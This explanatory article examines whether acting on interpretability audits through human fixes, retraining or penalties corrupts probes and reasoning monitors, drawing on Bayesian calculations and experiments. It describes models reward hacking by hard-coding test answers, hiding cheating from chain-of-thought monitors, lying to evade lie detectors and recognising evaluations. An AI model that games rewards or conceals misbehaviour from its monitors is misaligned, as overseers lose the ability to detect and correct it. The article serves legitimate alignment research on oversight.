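# Do human fixes based on interpretability audits corrupt the audit tools less than training against them?

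## Three ways to act on an interpretability finding

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained model, including which internal signals stand for which concepts and how the model gets from a question to an answer. Developers of large language models use it in audits. In an audit, people inspect a trained model with interpretability tools and tests to find hidden problems, such as a tendency to deceive users. A clean result means the audit found no problems.

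When an audit finds a problem, the developer will usually want to change the model. The change may remove the problem, or it may remove only the signs that the audit detected, so that the next audit finds nothing even though the model still misbehaves. Since at least 2022, AI safety researchers have argued over which ways of acting on a finding carry this risk, including whether it is safer for people to find and repair the cause than to train the model against the tool that caught it. Clean results matter because they can influence whether a model is deployed. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, expects audits to carry more weight in those decisions, and is unsure that current techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

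### A coding model that cheats on its tests

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write software. The model attempts a task, and its reward is the share of unit tests (short programs that compare the code's output with known answers) that its code passes. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely. At some point the model writes a sorting function that checks for the three lists in the test file and returns their stored answers without sorting anything. The function passes every test, so training makes this kind of hard-coding more frequent.

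Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through a shortcut the designers did not intend. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on the choice this company is about to face, gives nearly the same example.

The company could catch the hard-coding by reading the code if there isn't too much of it. Otherwise it has two kinds of tool. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. One tool, a reasoning monitor, is a second model that reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to return the expected values. It depends on the monitored model writing such plans down.

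A probe works on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it runs. It is a small classifier that reads them and estimates whether a concept, such as deception, is present. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a layman's guide to interpretability methods, explains the simplest kind with an imaginary AI of three neurons: a researcher gets it to think about cats in various contexts and averages the activations. For deception, the researcher would compare activations from honest and dishonest answers and look for the direction that best separates them. The probe then computes

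score = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is that direction and b is a constant. A high score means probable deception. The probe is cheap to run, but it covers one direction only, and deception that the model represents along some other direction gets a low score.

Now the probe flags the coding model. The company can respond in three ways.

It can train against the tool, which means using the tool's reading as a penalty or reward while the model is trained. In the simplest version the quantity that training minimises becomes

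task loss + λ × probe score

where λ sets how heavily the probe counts. At each step the training procedure calculates which small change to every weight would lower this total, and the calculation now runs through the probe. Two sorts of change lower the probe's term. The model can stop hard-coding, or it can go on hard-coding with activations that no longer lie along w. The formula does not distinguish between them, and since hard-coding still passes the tests, only honest coding risks a worse task loss. A change after which misbehaviour continues but the tool no longer shows it is called obfuscation.

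The company could instead subtract the score from the reward, so that no such calculation passes through the probe. Training can still produce obfuscation this way, but more slowly. Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), describes a system with two deceptive plans available, only one of which sets off an anti-deception probe. If the undetected plan ever occurs by chance, it earns more reward, and training makes it more common. Byrnes has in mind a brain-like design where the reward cannot directly rewrite the part of the system that the probe reads, and ordinary language models lack even that protection.

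Or the company can make an audit-informed fix, which is a change to data, environments or rewards that people choose after learning what an audit found. Engineers read the flagged attempts and notice that the model could open the test file. They move the file out of reach, add tests with fresh inputs and train again, so hard-coding no longer earns reward. The probe's score never enters the training signal, so training never updates the weights to lower it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that targeted interventions like this push more towards good behaviour and less towards hidden misbehaviour.

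The last option is for the company to keep discarding the model and training another until one passes the probe. Nobody looks for the loophole, so every new run still rewards hard-coding. The model that finally passes may be honest, or it may hard-code in a way the probe misses.

These responses differ in what the audit feeds back into training, not in whether people are involved. Byrnes points out that the "interpretability system" in a training loop can be anything that takes in activations and outputs numbers, including a team of researchers who study each activation state for a week and rate it for scheming from 0 to 10. If their rating feeds into the reward, training optimizes against the researchers just as it would against a probe. An audit-informed fix gives people a description of a cause, which they use to redesign the training, rather than a number for the model to lower. This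 difference can shrink if a team tries ten fixes and keeps whichever one stops the probe from firing, because the team has then selected on the number, however good its theory of the cause.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure people optimise tends to stop tracking what they meant it to measure. For the coding model, the measure is the probe's score and the goal is code that does its job.

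El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal, especially its tail, meaning how often very large gaps occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it does harm. Long tails favour the strong law. In the example, a heavier penalty would not increase the amount of honest code under the weak law, and would increase hard-coding under the strong law. To tell which applies, a developer would need to know how often the probe makes very large errors, and those are the hardest readings to collect.

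David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, all of which can arise in an audit. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises each variant in a line.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about how agents reason and act within the world, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Probe scores contain noise, so if a company trains twenty models and keeps the one with the lowest score, part of that low score is luck. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

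*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the correlation held. Researchers fit a probe to activations from ordinary models. After long training against the probe, a model may produce activations unlike those in that sample, and the probe's score may then be meaningless. The change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to anticipate.

In *causal* Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against a learned model of answer quality, illustrates this with length. Informative answers are often long, so length predicts quality, but rewarding length only produces longer answers. Similarly, the deception probe might respond to the coding model's recognition that a task is too hard for it, which tends to precede hard-coding. Penalizing what the probe detects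 could suppress that recognition without reducing the hard-coding.

*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone, which in an audit can be the model itself, deliberately games the measure. Evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, would help the model do this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this variant aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for such strategies, and cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025), of the AI company Anthropic, now reports signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being evaluated. OpenAI describes the worry as a model "acting more aligned because it knows it's in an alignment evaluation".

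Only the adversarial variant requires a model with goals concerning the audit. The three responses differ in how exposed they are to the other variants. Restarting until a model passes mostly risks the regressional variant, since it selects among finished models. Training against a tool adjusts every weight over many steps and can push the model into the range where the extremal variant occurs. An audit-informed fix is most exposed to the causal variant, because engineers may block something that accompanied the hard-coding and leave its source in place.

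### Two kinds of damage

A developer who says that a response has corrupted the probe might mean that the probe now detects less of the same misbehaviour than before. They could also mean that the probe works exactly as it did, but a clean result is now weaker evidence that the model is honest.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 1,000 models a training method produces hard-code their answers. Eighty of those store the answers in a plain table, and the probe catches 76 of them. The other 20 disguise the hard-coding, and the probe catches 4. Assume the probe never flags a model that doesn't hard-code. The chance that a model hard-codes its answers is then 10% before the audit and 20 in 920, or about 2.2%, after a clean result.

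| Situation | Hard-coders per 1,000 models | Hard-coders the probe catches | Risk before the audit | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response yet | 100 | 80 | 10% | 2.2% |
| A penalty that only hides hard-coding | 100 | 10 | 10% | 9.1% |
| A repair that ends plain tables only | 20 | 4 | 2% | 1.6% |

The penalty in the second row damaged the probe, which now misses most of the models that hard-code, even though as many do so as before. This is a bad outcome of training against a tool. A penalty that also reduced hard-coding would look better.

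In the third row, the probe is intact and would still flag any model it would have flagged before the repair. But the repair has removed the cases the probe was good at catching, and most of those that remain are the kind it misses. A clean result used to cut the risk from 10% to 2.2%, and now it cuts it only from 2% to 1.6%. The repair was still worth making, because a model that passes is safer than before. The danger is that a developer will still assume the probe's old catch rate of 80% and estimate the remaining risk at about 0.4%, a quarter of the true figure.

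Repetition makes this worse. *Don't You Mean the Most Conditionally Forbidden Technique?* compares the process to natural selection. Interpretability tools catch some bad behaviours, the developer eliminates those, further training for capability creates new ones, and after many rounds the remaining bad behaviours are ones the tools cannot detect. The essay makes this argument against training on interpretability techniques, but it applies whenever someone keeps removing whatever the tools catch, including through repairs and restarts.

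Restarting training until a model passes the probe doesn't change the probe, and it doesn't necessarily change the kinds of hard-coding that training produces. But a company that has thrown away thirty models in a row has learned that its method mostly produces models that hard-code, so it should be more suspicious of the thirty-first. Matt MacDermott has argued that using a detector to validate models is still very different from training against it.

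A developer can check for either kind of damage with a held-out tool, a detection method kept out of both training and redesign. If it flags models that the probe passes, the probe's clean results deserve less trust. In the discussion under Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one critic objects to training on internals on the grounds that interpretability tools have to serve as the "held-out test set for alignment".

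### The warning, the rule and the ranking

The best-known warning comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of reasons to expect that attempts to align a very powerful AI will fail. He wrote that optimising explicitly against a detector of unaligned thoughts works partly towards more aligned thoughts and partly towards unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect, and concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky thus grants that some of the pressure does what the developer wants, but his warning does not establish how much.

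In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Mowshowitz (2025) turned the warning into a rule. If an AI produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can analyse M with a technique T, the developer should train only on X, never on M or T. Developers use T to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it, so they can no longer detect misbehaviour where they most need to. Not everyone fully accepts this rule. The interpretability company Goodfire uses probes as reward signals, and *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026) argues that the real problem is training on every reliable method at once.

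Taken literally, the rule permits the engineers' repair, because after they move the test file, the model trains only on its outputs. But they moved the file because of T, and the rule leaves unclear whether pressure that acts through people's decisions counts.

Hubinger wants developers to use interpretability to monitor models during training and to work out fixes. But he also thinks it plausible that they will be able to identify misaligned models reliably and have no good way to fix them, short of training against the signal that revealed the problem, "risking Goodharting it". An audit-informed fix requires people to find the cause. The coding model's loophole was an open file, but the source of a general disposition to deceive may be much harder to locate.

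The claim that repairs do less damage than penalties appears most directly in the comments under Hubinger's post. One commenter proposed rolling a model back whenever interpretability reveals misalignment, as a safer alternative to training on the signal. Another replied that rolling back is itself a form of training based on such oversight, and described a spectrum of four responses to an imagined "evilness detector". In the commenter's view, all four create some pressure towards obfuscation, and each creates less than the one before. The first is to add the rate at which the detector fires to the loss function. The second is to keep the detector out of training but "hill climb" on it, making whatever changes improve its reading. The third is to work out mechanistically what went wrong each time the detector fires, and modify training to fix it. The fourth is to demand a global moratorium,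 destroy the hardware and try a new paradigm years later, repeating this until a paradigm's detector never fires.

Training against a tool comes first on this spectrum, and an audit-informed fix comes third. Restarting training until a model passes fits best under hill-climbing, which would place it between them, though the moratorium is also a very slow form of restarting, with a new recipe each time. The commenter gives no calculation or experiment to support the order. The comment also suggests training on almost none of the tools unless there are many and their errors are not closely correlated, hill-climbing on some, and keeping the best for warning of problems. It describes the outcome as a race between optimisation pressure for alignment and optimisation pressure for obfuscation. On that view, a gentle response can still lose if it does even less to make the model honest than to hide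 its dishonesty.

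## What probability theory says about penalising, discarding and repairing models

In 2025 Matt MacDermott did a calculation for two of the responses the commenter ranked: training against a tool and restarting training until a model passes.

### One test, used in two ways

In his example, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. But 90% of the ideas would produce a misaligned one. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent because a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails can produce another misaligned model that passes.

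Suppose the developer keeps the test until training is over, discards any model that fails, and trains another from an idea picked at random. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 give aligned models, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 give misaligned models, and 90 of those pass too. So half the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

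The likelihood ratio is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones, which here is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A pass therefore raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%.

Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training loss. A small change would make any failing misaligned model pass, and the penalty rewards that change. If training always makes it, all 900 misaligned models pass, the likelihood ratio drops to about 1, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%.

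MacDermott is less sure of the 10% than of the 50%. The 50% follows from the setup, because the developer draws at random from the models that pass. The 10% depends on the path that training takes through the space of weights, which the numbers in the example don't determine, though he thinks 10% is the likely result. He compares this to a search for a French speaker. If someone stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, the first to manage it probably speaks French. If a poster round the corner has already announced the sentence and a large cash prize, the first passer-by will look up the translation.

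Discarding is expensive, however, because only 18% of runs pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six models to get one that does. A developer who can afford only three has a 45% chance of seeing a pass. If all three fail and the developer ships the third anyway, that model has about a 1% chance of being aligned. Overall, a developer who follows this policy ships an aligned model only 23% of the time.

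Discarding models that fail also can't make up for a bad test. In MacDermott's less favourable case, 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A pass then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or a probability of about 2%. A better test would help more than more attempts. In the original example, adding a second test of the same quality, with errors unrelated to the first's, would raise the probability that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%, although only 9% of runs would pass both tests.

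### What a penalty does to the base rate

MacDermott's comparison holds the share of aligned models fixed at 10% and lets the penalty change only the test. A published reply objects that a penalty can change both. It also disputes that alignment measures divide neatly into training and validation measures, since ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise points out that the leading alignment methods train on ratings from human or AI judges.

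Bayes' rule applies under any training method, but each method has its own starting odds of alignment and its own likelihood ratio. A penalty therefore beats discarding if it multiplies the odds of alignment by more than it divides the likelihood ratio. In MacDermott's example, the penalty reduces the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1, so it would have to make more than half of all runs aligned to beat discarding, which would be hard to achieve. A smaller reduction is easier to offset. If a penalty raised the aligned share from 10% to 25% and cut the likelihood ratio from 9 to 4, a model that passed would have 4:3 odds of being aligned, or a 57% chance, compared with 50% under discarding.

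The reply also questions how much the passing neighbour matters. If the rest of the training loss favours the failing misaligned model over its passing neighbour by ten units, a penalty of one unit is too small to move training to the neighbour, and the test keeps most of its value. Timing could matter as well, because a weak model early in training may be unable to fool a test that it could fool later. A penalty applied early might therefore steer the model before its values settle. The reply doesn't test this conjecture about how values form in models.

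Even discarding models can backfire with some measures. If a developer favours models that admit to few mistakes, a mostly aligned model that admits its occasional errors may fail, while a misaligned model that never admits any passes. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and the developer would do better to keep the first model it trains than to wait for one that passes.

These objections refute the general rule that a developer should never train on a measure of alignment, but they don't show that a given penalty does more good than harm. To judge that, a developer needs to estimate how far the penalty raises the base rate, and the test can't be used for this once the developer has trained against it.

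### Why the failed runs count

The 50% also assumes that ideas succeed or fail independently, but training runs at one company share an architecture, most of their data and the theories of the same few hundred people. A commenter on MacDermott's post expected the outcomes to be strongly correlated, because alignment may be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. If so, a failed run is evidence that alignment is hard.

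Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one in which 60% of runs produce an aligned model and one in which none do. The test is the same as before.

In the first world a run passes with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and 0.54 of that comes from aligned models. In the second world a run passes with probability 0.1, always wrongly. If the very first run passes, the chance that the model is aligned is

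(0.5 × 0.54) / (0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 79%

Now suppose that five runs fail and the sixth passes. Five failures in a row have probability 0.42⁵ ≈ 0.013 in the first world and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 in the second. The equal starting weights cancel, which leaves

(0.013 × 0.54) / (0.013 × 0.58 + 0.590 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0071 / 0.0666 ≈ 11%

| Failed runs before the pass | Chance of being in the first world, before the passing run | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
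|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 79% |
| 1 | 32% | 68% |
| 2 | 18% | 52% |
| 3 | 9% | 35% |
| 4 | 5% | 20% |
| 5 | 2% | 11% |

A developer who treated the runs as independent, each with the average 30% chance of success, would also calculate 79% for a first-run pass, but would still calculate 79% for a pass that came after five or fifty failures.

Outsiders can infer less if the company reports only that its model passed. A company that restarts for as long as necessary will eventually get a pass in either world, so a pass alone doesn't distinguish between them. The chance of alignment is then 0.5 × (0.54 / 0.58), or about 47%. A reader who assumed a single run would put it at 79%.

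The two worlds are deliberately extreme. If 50% of runs succeeded in one and 10% in the other, a pass on the first run would again give 79%, and a pass after five failures would give 58%. This drop is smaller, but calculating it still requires knowing how many runs failed. A company that reports a clean result should therefore also report that number, including any runs it stopped early because the readings looked bad.

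The failures are more useful for identifying bad training ideas than for lowering confidence in the final model. The reply to MacDermott recommends using a good test on throwaway runs and dropping the ideas it shows to be bad, which is better than drawing from the same list again. In the two-worlds example, after five failures, a company has a 98% chance of being in the world where none of its ideas work.

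### A fix that cures or hides

Neither response involves repairing anything. To add repair, take a model that an audit has flagged and suppose that a fix has three possible outcomes. With probability c it cures the model. With probability h it hides the problem, so that the model still misbehaves and always passes. Otherwise it changes nothing. Let a be the pass rate of aligned models and f the pass rate of models whose misalignment the tool can still detect. The chance that a model which passes the next audit is cured is

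ca / (ca + h + (1 − c − h)f)

The numerator counts cured models that pass. The denominator adds the hidden ones, all of which pass, and the unchanged ones that slip through.

With a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, as in MacDermott's test, a fix with c = 0.3 and h = 0.1 gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.10 + 0.06), or 63%. A fix with c = 0.1 and h = 0.3 gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.30 + 0.06), or 20%.

The model is illustrative, and these values of c and h are invented, but it reproduces MacDermott's figures. With c = 0.1, it gives 50% for discarding when h = 0, and 10% for a penalty when h = 0.9 and every aligned model passes. So discarding and penalising are two ends of a scale, and a real repair falls somewhere between them, depending on c and h.

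A more sensitive tool helps little. An unchanged model that failed once will probably fail again, so f may well be lower than 0.1. But even at f = 0 the two results rise only to 73% and 23%, because the hidden models still pass. The results depend almost entirely on how large c is relative to h. In these terms, Yudkowsky's warning is that c and h are both above zero.

The audit can't show which of the two is larger. In the first example 43% of repaired models pass, and in the second 45% do. A company comparing the two kinds of fix by pass rate would see almost no difference, and would slightly prefer the one that mostly hides the problem.

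A held-out tool can separate cured models from those whose problem is only hidden. Suppose a second tool, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, passes 90% of cured models, 30% of hidden ones and 10% of unchanged ones. A model that passes both tools then has an 87% probability of being cured in the first example and 46% in the second. These figures depend on the second tool detecting what the first one misses. If a fix hides the problem from both, passing the second tool adds very little evidence of a cure.

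### How each response reaches the model's activations

The formula takes h as given, but h probably differs between the responses because they affect the weights in different ways.

Consider first a probe score added to the loss. For the linear probe w · a + b, where a is now the list of activations and θ stands for the model's weights, the penalty's contribution to the gradient is

λ w · ∂a/∂θ

This expression gives how to change each weight so that the activations move away from w. It contains no term for the code that the model writes, so the model can learn to hide its cheating without first producing a disguised form of it by chance.

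A probe score used as a reward acts less directly. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, the model samples several answers y to a task x, each answer gets a reward, and the weights move along

E[A ∇ log π(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and A, the advantage, is how far that answer's reward exceeded the group average. The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The probe affects this update only through A, so the update raises the probability of some sampled answers and lowers that of others. If the probe reads the model being trained, the full gradient of the expected reward has a second term, E[∇R], which requires differentiating through the probe. Policy-gradient methods such as this one omit that term.

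In this view, training works like selection in a population. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an account of how one language model was trained, predicts a behaviour's growth from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how far its reward exceeded that of the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, its equation predicted the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. A disguised hack that the model never samples can't spread this way. But rarity alone gives weak protection. Under a simple replicator equation, the standard model of such growth, a behaviour's log-odds rise at a steady rate as long as its advantage lasts. So a behaviour that starts at one in 10,000 answers takes only about twice as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts at one in 100.

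#### Where the reweighting picture fails

Reweighting answers isn't all that happens, because the update also changes the network that reads and writes them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separate the two effects with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be any score for a trait, such as a probe's reading on an answer, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The change in the average score is

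ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The covariance term measures selection, in which answers with high scores become more or less common. The other term measures transmission, in which the same text gets a different score because the model now represents it differently. Transmission is zero for a trait that can be judged from the text alone, but it can be nonzero for a probe that reads the model's current representations, so the probe can stop flagging an answer it used to flag.

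Selection alone can change traits that nobody rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions with a suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the same way, a repair that never uses the probe's score can still shift the probe's average reading if the answers it encourages happen to get different readings from the rest. Their equation also tracked internal features closely, but they had frozen the layers up to the point of measurement, which forces transmission to zero. The experiment therefore does not show how large transmission gets in ordinary training.

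Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that ordinary reward penalties, with no gradient running through the probe, can shift the activations that the probe reads by enough to matter. In their coding experiments, the models first learned kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start, and the activations shifted later, once cheating was common. So the claim that a reward only reweights outputs describes the formula for a single update but does not reliably predict the effect of a long run. One plausible reason is that all answers share the same weights, so making a low-scoring answer more likely also changes how the network represents every other answer.

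The starting model matters too. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained two checkpoints of one language model on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards. On one of these sets, the later checkpoint's arithmetic accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the earlier one's by 0.6. A value of h measured on one model may therefore not carry over to the next.

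#### Closing the direct route

A developer can rule out transmission by having the probe read a model other than the one being trained. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe's score to reward a model for writing useful training tasks. The probe reads each task through a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, uses the same method to reduce false statements. Using a frozen copy sets Δs to zero in the Price equation and leaves the selection term in place. The model can still learn to write text that the frozen copy misreads.

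Freezing the probe is a separate choice. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that Neel Nanda worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so than about keeping it fixed. A model that evades one fixed probe has probably left a signal that a new probe can find after training, but a model that has had to evade a series of probes may no longer represent the concept in an easily probed form. Nanda expects retraining to make the penalty more effective, so c may rise along with h.

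Another option is to drop flagged answers from training without penalising them, which Wong and colleagues call screening. Under screening, the activations the probe reads did not shift, but some models still cheated in ways the probe had always missed. Across their experiments, a stronger signal from the monitor suppressed more cheating but also raised the risk of evasion, so we can't tell from the signal's strength how c compares with h either.

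#### Blind spots and random errors

Part of h depends on the kind of error a tool makes. In the coding task that Wong and colleagues used, passing the tests earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of cheating answers, misses the rest at random, and deducts 3 points for each catch. A cheating answer then earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns about 1.25 even after false alarms. Honest attempts therefore earn more on average, and the model can't learn a pattern in the misses because they are random.

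If the monitor has the same accuracy but all its misses are in one recognisable style of cheating, answers in that style keep the full 3.5 points, nearly three times what the model gets by answering honestly. Real monitors have blind spots of this kind, which helps explain why simulated monitors with random errors did better in these experiments than probes and AI judges of similar accuracy. The example also suggests that c depends on the model's ability, because a model gains less by cheating the more often it can solve the task honestly.

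#### What a human fix passes on

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* sketches one way to produce the description that an audit-informed fix relies on. A judge that detects misbehaviour describes it at several levels of generality, and developers draw a principle from the description and train the model on that principle. For the coding model, the description might be "it read the expected answers from the test file". Moving the file stops that kind of hard-coding, including instances the probe would have missed. The main reason to expect a smaller h is that neither the probe's gradient nor its effect on A enters the training.

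Human fixes can still corrupt the probe. Suppose the engineers add training examples in which the model writes a line about solving the problem properly before it starts. If the probe responds to the absence of such thoughts, its reading will improve whether or not the model stops cheating. This is more likely when the engineers get only a vague description of the problem. If they are told that "the deception probe fired on these forty answers", they learn almost nothing about the cause, and the obvious next step is to look for whatever makes the probe stop firing.

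### When people search for a clean reading

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that one benefit of detecting misalignment is that developers can then iterate on ways to remove it, and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether iterating against a detector really differs from optimising against it, which the reader thought would likely lead to hidden misalignment.

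The formula suggests that the answer depends on how people choose the fixes. Suppose a team has no good theory of the fault and tries whatever comes to mind. Each attempt has a 2% chance of curing the model and an 8% chance of hiding the problem. Assume that the model passes the audit in either case and fails if it is unchanged. A single attempt then has a 10% chance of passing. If the team makes up to ten separate attempts, each on a fresh copy of the flagged model, and stops at the first pass, its chance of getting a pass rises to 65%, but the chance that the passing model is cured stays at 20%.

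This assumes that the attempts are blind. A team that watches the readings and builds on whichever change lowered them most can do worse, because it is then following the probe's gradient by hand. This is far slower than gradient descent, which adjusts every weight at every step, but it moves the model in the same direction. MacDermott concedes that validation has a similar problem, since developers use the scores of earlier ideas to choose later ones rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes. He still considers this much closer to random search than to gradient descent. How quickly such reuse makes a test unreliable is an empirical question.

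A team that understands the fault has better odds, but it may not be sure that its diagnosis is right. Suppose the diagnosis is equally likely to be good, with fixes that cure the fault 30% of the time and hide it 10% of the time, or useless, with the 2% and 8% rates above. If the first fix produces a clean result, the probability that the model is cured is 0.16 / 0.25, or 64%. If five fixes fail and the sixth produces a clean result, the probability falls to 39%, because the failures are evidence against the diagnosis, just as failed runs are evidence against a training method. A company that reports a successful repair should therefore also report how many repairs it tried.

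## Controlled experiments that train models against probes and reasoning monitors

When researchers know exactly where a model's loophole is, they can check every answer for cheating without the audit tool, so they can tell a cure (probability c) from a hidden problem (probability h). Several groups have trained models against probes and reasoning monitors under these conditions. Some of the models became honest, and others learned to evade the probe or monitor.

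### Penalties on written reasoning

The best-known experiment appears in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues. They first watched a frontier model while it trained on coding tasks that required editing a partly written code repository until every unit test passed. GPT-4o, serving as the reasoning monitor, caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions, because the model's reasoning often included plans to cheat, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

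Baker and colleagues then trained coding agents, lowering the reward whenever their reasoning set off the monitor, and compared them with agents trained without this penalty. The penalised agents cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of their remaining cheating. In one example, an unpenalised agent wrote that it would skip all the tests and then did so. A penalised agent wrote about where the bug might be, then replaced a test's check with a line that does nothing.

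So c and h were both above zero, as Yudkowsky's warning implies. OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on the chain of thought of frontier models. It grants that light pressure can make models more capable and better behaved, but warns that developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

The main objection to this experiment is that, during the penalty runs, the monitor read the agent's reasoning but not its actions. OpenAI set it up this way to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a comment by Josh Levy, who argues that this made hiding the easiest way to avoid the penalty. The agent could keep editing the tests and change only what it wrote in its reasoning. If the monitor had also read the edits, honest work might have been the easier way to avoid the penalty. OpenAI itself says that the kind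 of cheating in its example was possible only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions.

Levy is probably right that the design exaggerates how much models would hide under a better monitor. But letting a monitor see a model's actions doesn't guarantee honesty. In Wong and colleagues' coding experiments, the models wrote no reasoning, so the AI judge that penalised them read the code itself, and most of those runs still ended in cheating.

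Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, propose a way to predict when pressure on reasoning does harm. They split the reward into one term that depends on the final output and one that depends on the chain of thought, then classify the two as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict before training starts. In OpenAI's experiment the terms were in conflict, because the output term rewarded tests passed by cheating and the chain-of-thought term penalized the thoughts that led to the cheating. A reward for writing in full sentences would probably be orthogonal to the output term, since full sentences have little effect on which answer that term rewards. A reward for checking one's work could be aligned with the output term, if careful checking also leads to better answers.

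The framework predicts that conflicting terms make the chain of thought less useful to an overseer, orthogonal terms leave it unchanged, and aligned terms improve it. Kaufmann and colleagues classified environments this way, then trained language models in them. They report that conflicting terms made the chain of thought less useful for oversight and were also difficult to optimise.

The same framework suggests that a monitor could become safer to train on once engineers have closed a loophole, because a penalty on thoughts about using the loophole would no longer conflict with the output reward. This is an inference from the framework, and it would fail if the model had other loopholes the engineers didn't know about.

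Keeping a reasoning monitor out of training isn't enough to protect it, either. OpenAI had proposed penalising models only with monitors without access to the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026), by Drori and colleagues, shows that this can still produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour. One cause is that a model trained to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. The other is that each token depends on the ones before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. An audit-informed fix that adds a new penalty on outputs would carry the same risk, even without any training on the reasoning.

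### How accurate the detector has to be

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) gives evidence that the same training method can lead to either outcome. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of 65,000 chat examples. Each has a system prompt that states some facts, a user question about them, and two possible answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

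Cundy and Gleave trained a probe on 5% of the examples to detect lies, then used it to help label the rest. Their simulated labellers scored a truthful answer at 1, a detected lie at −1 and an undetected lie at 2. This imitates a company whose cheaper raters prefer a pleasant falsehood unless the detector flags it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the resulting preferences and used GPT-4o to judge whether the trained model's answers were deceptive. Its judgements matched human labels 91% of the time.

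When the model was trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, how often it lied depended sharply on the share of lies the detector caught. With detectors that caught less than about 70%, the trained models lied in more than 85% of their answers and nearly always evaded the detector. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied 93% of the time, while another trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time.

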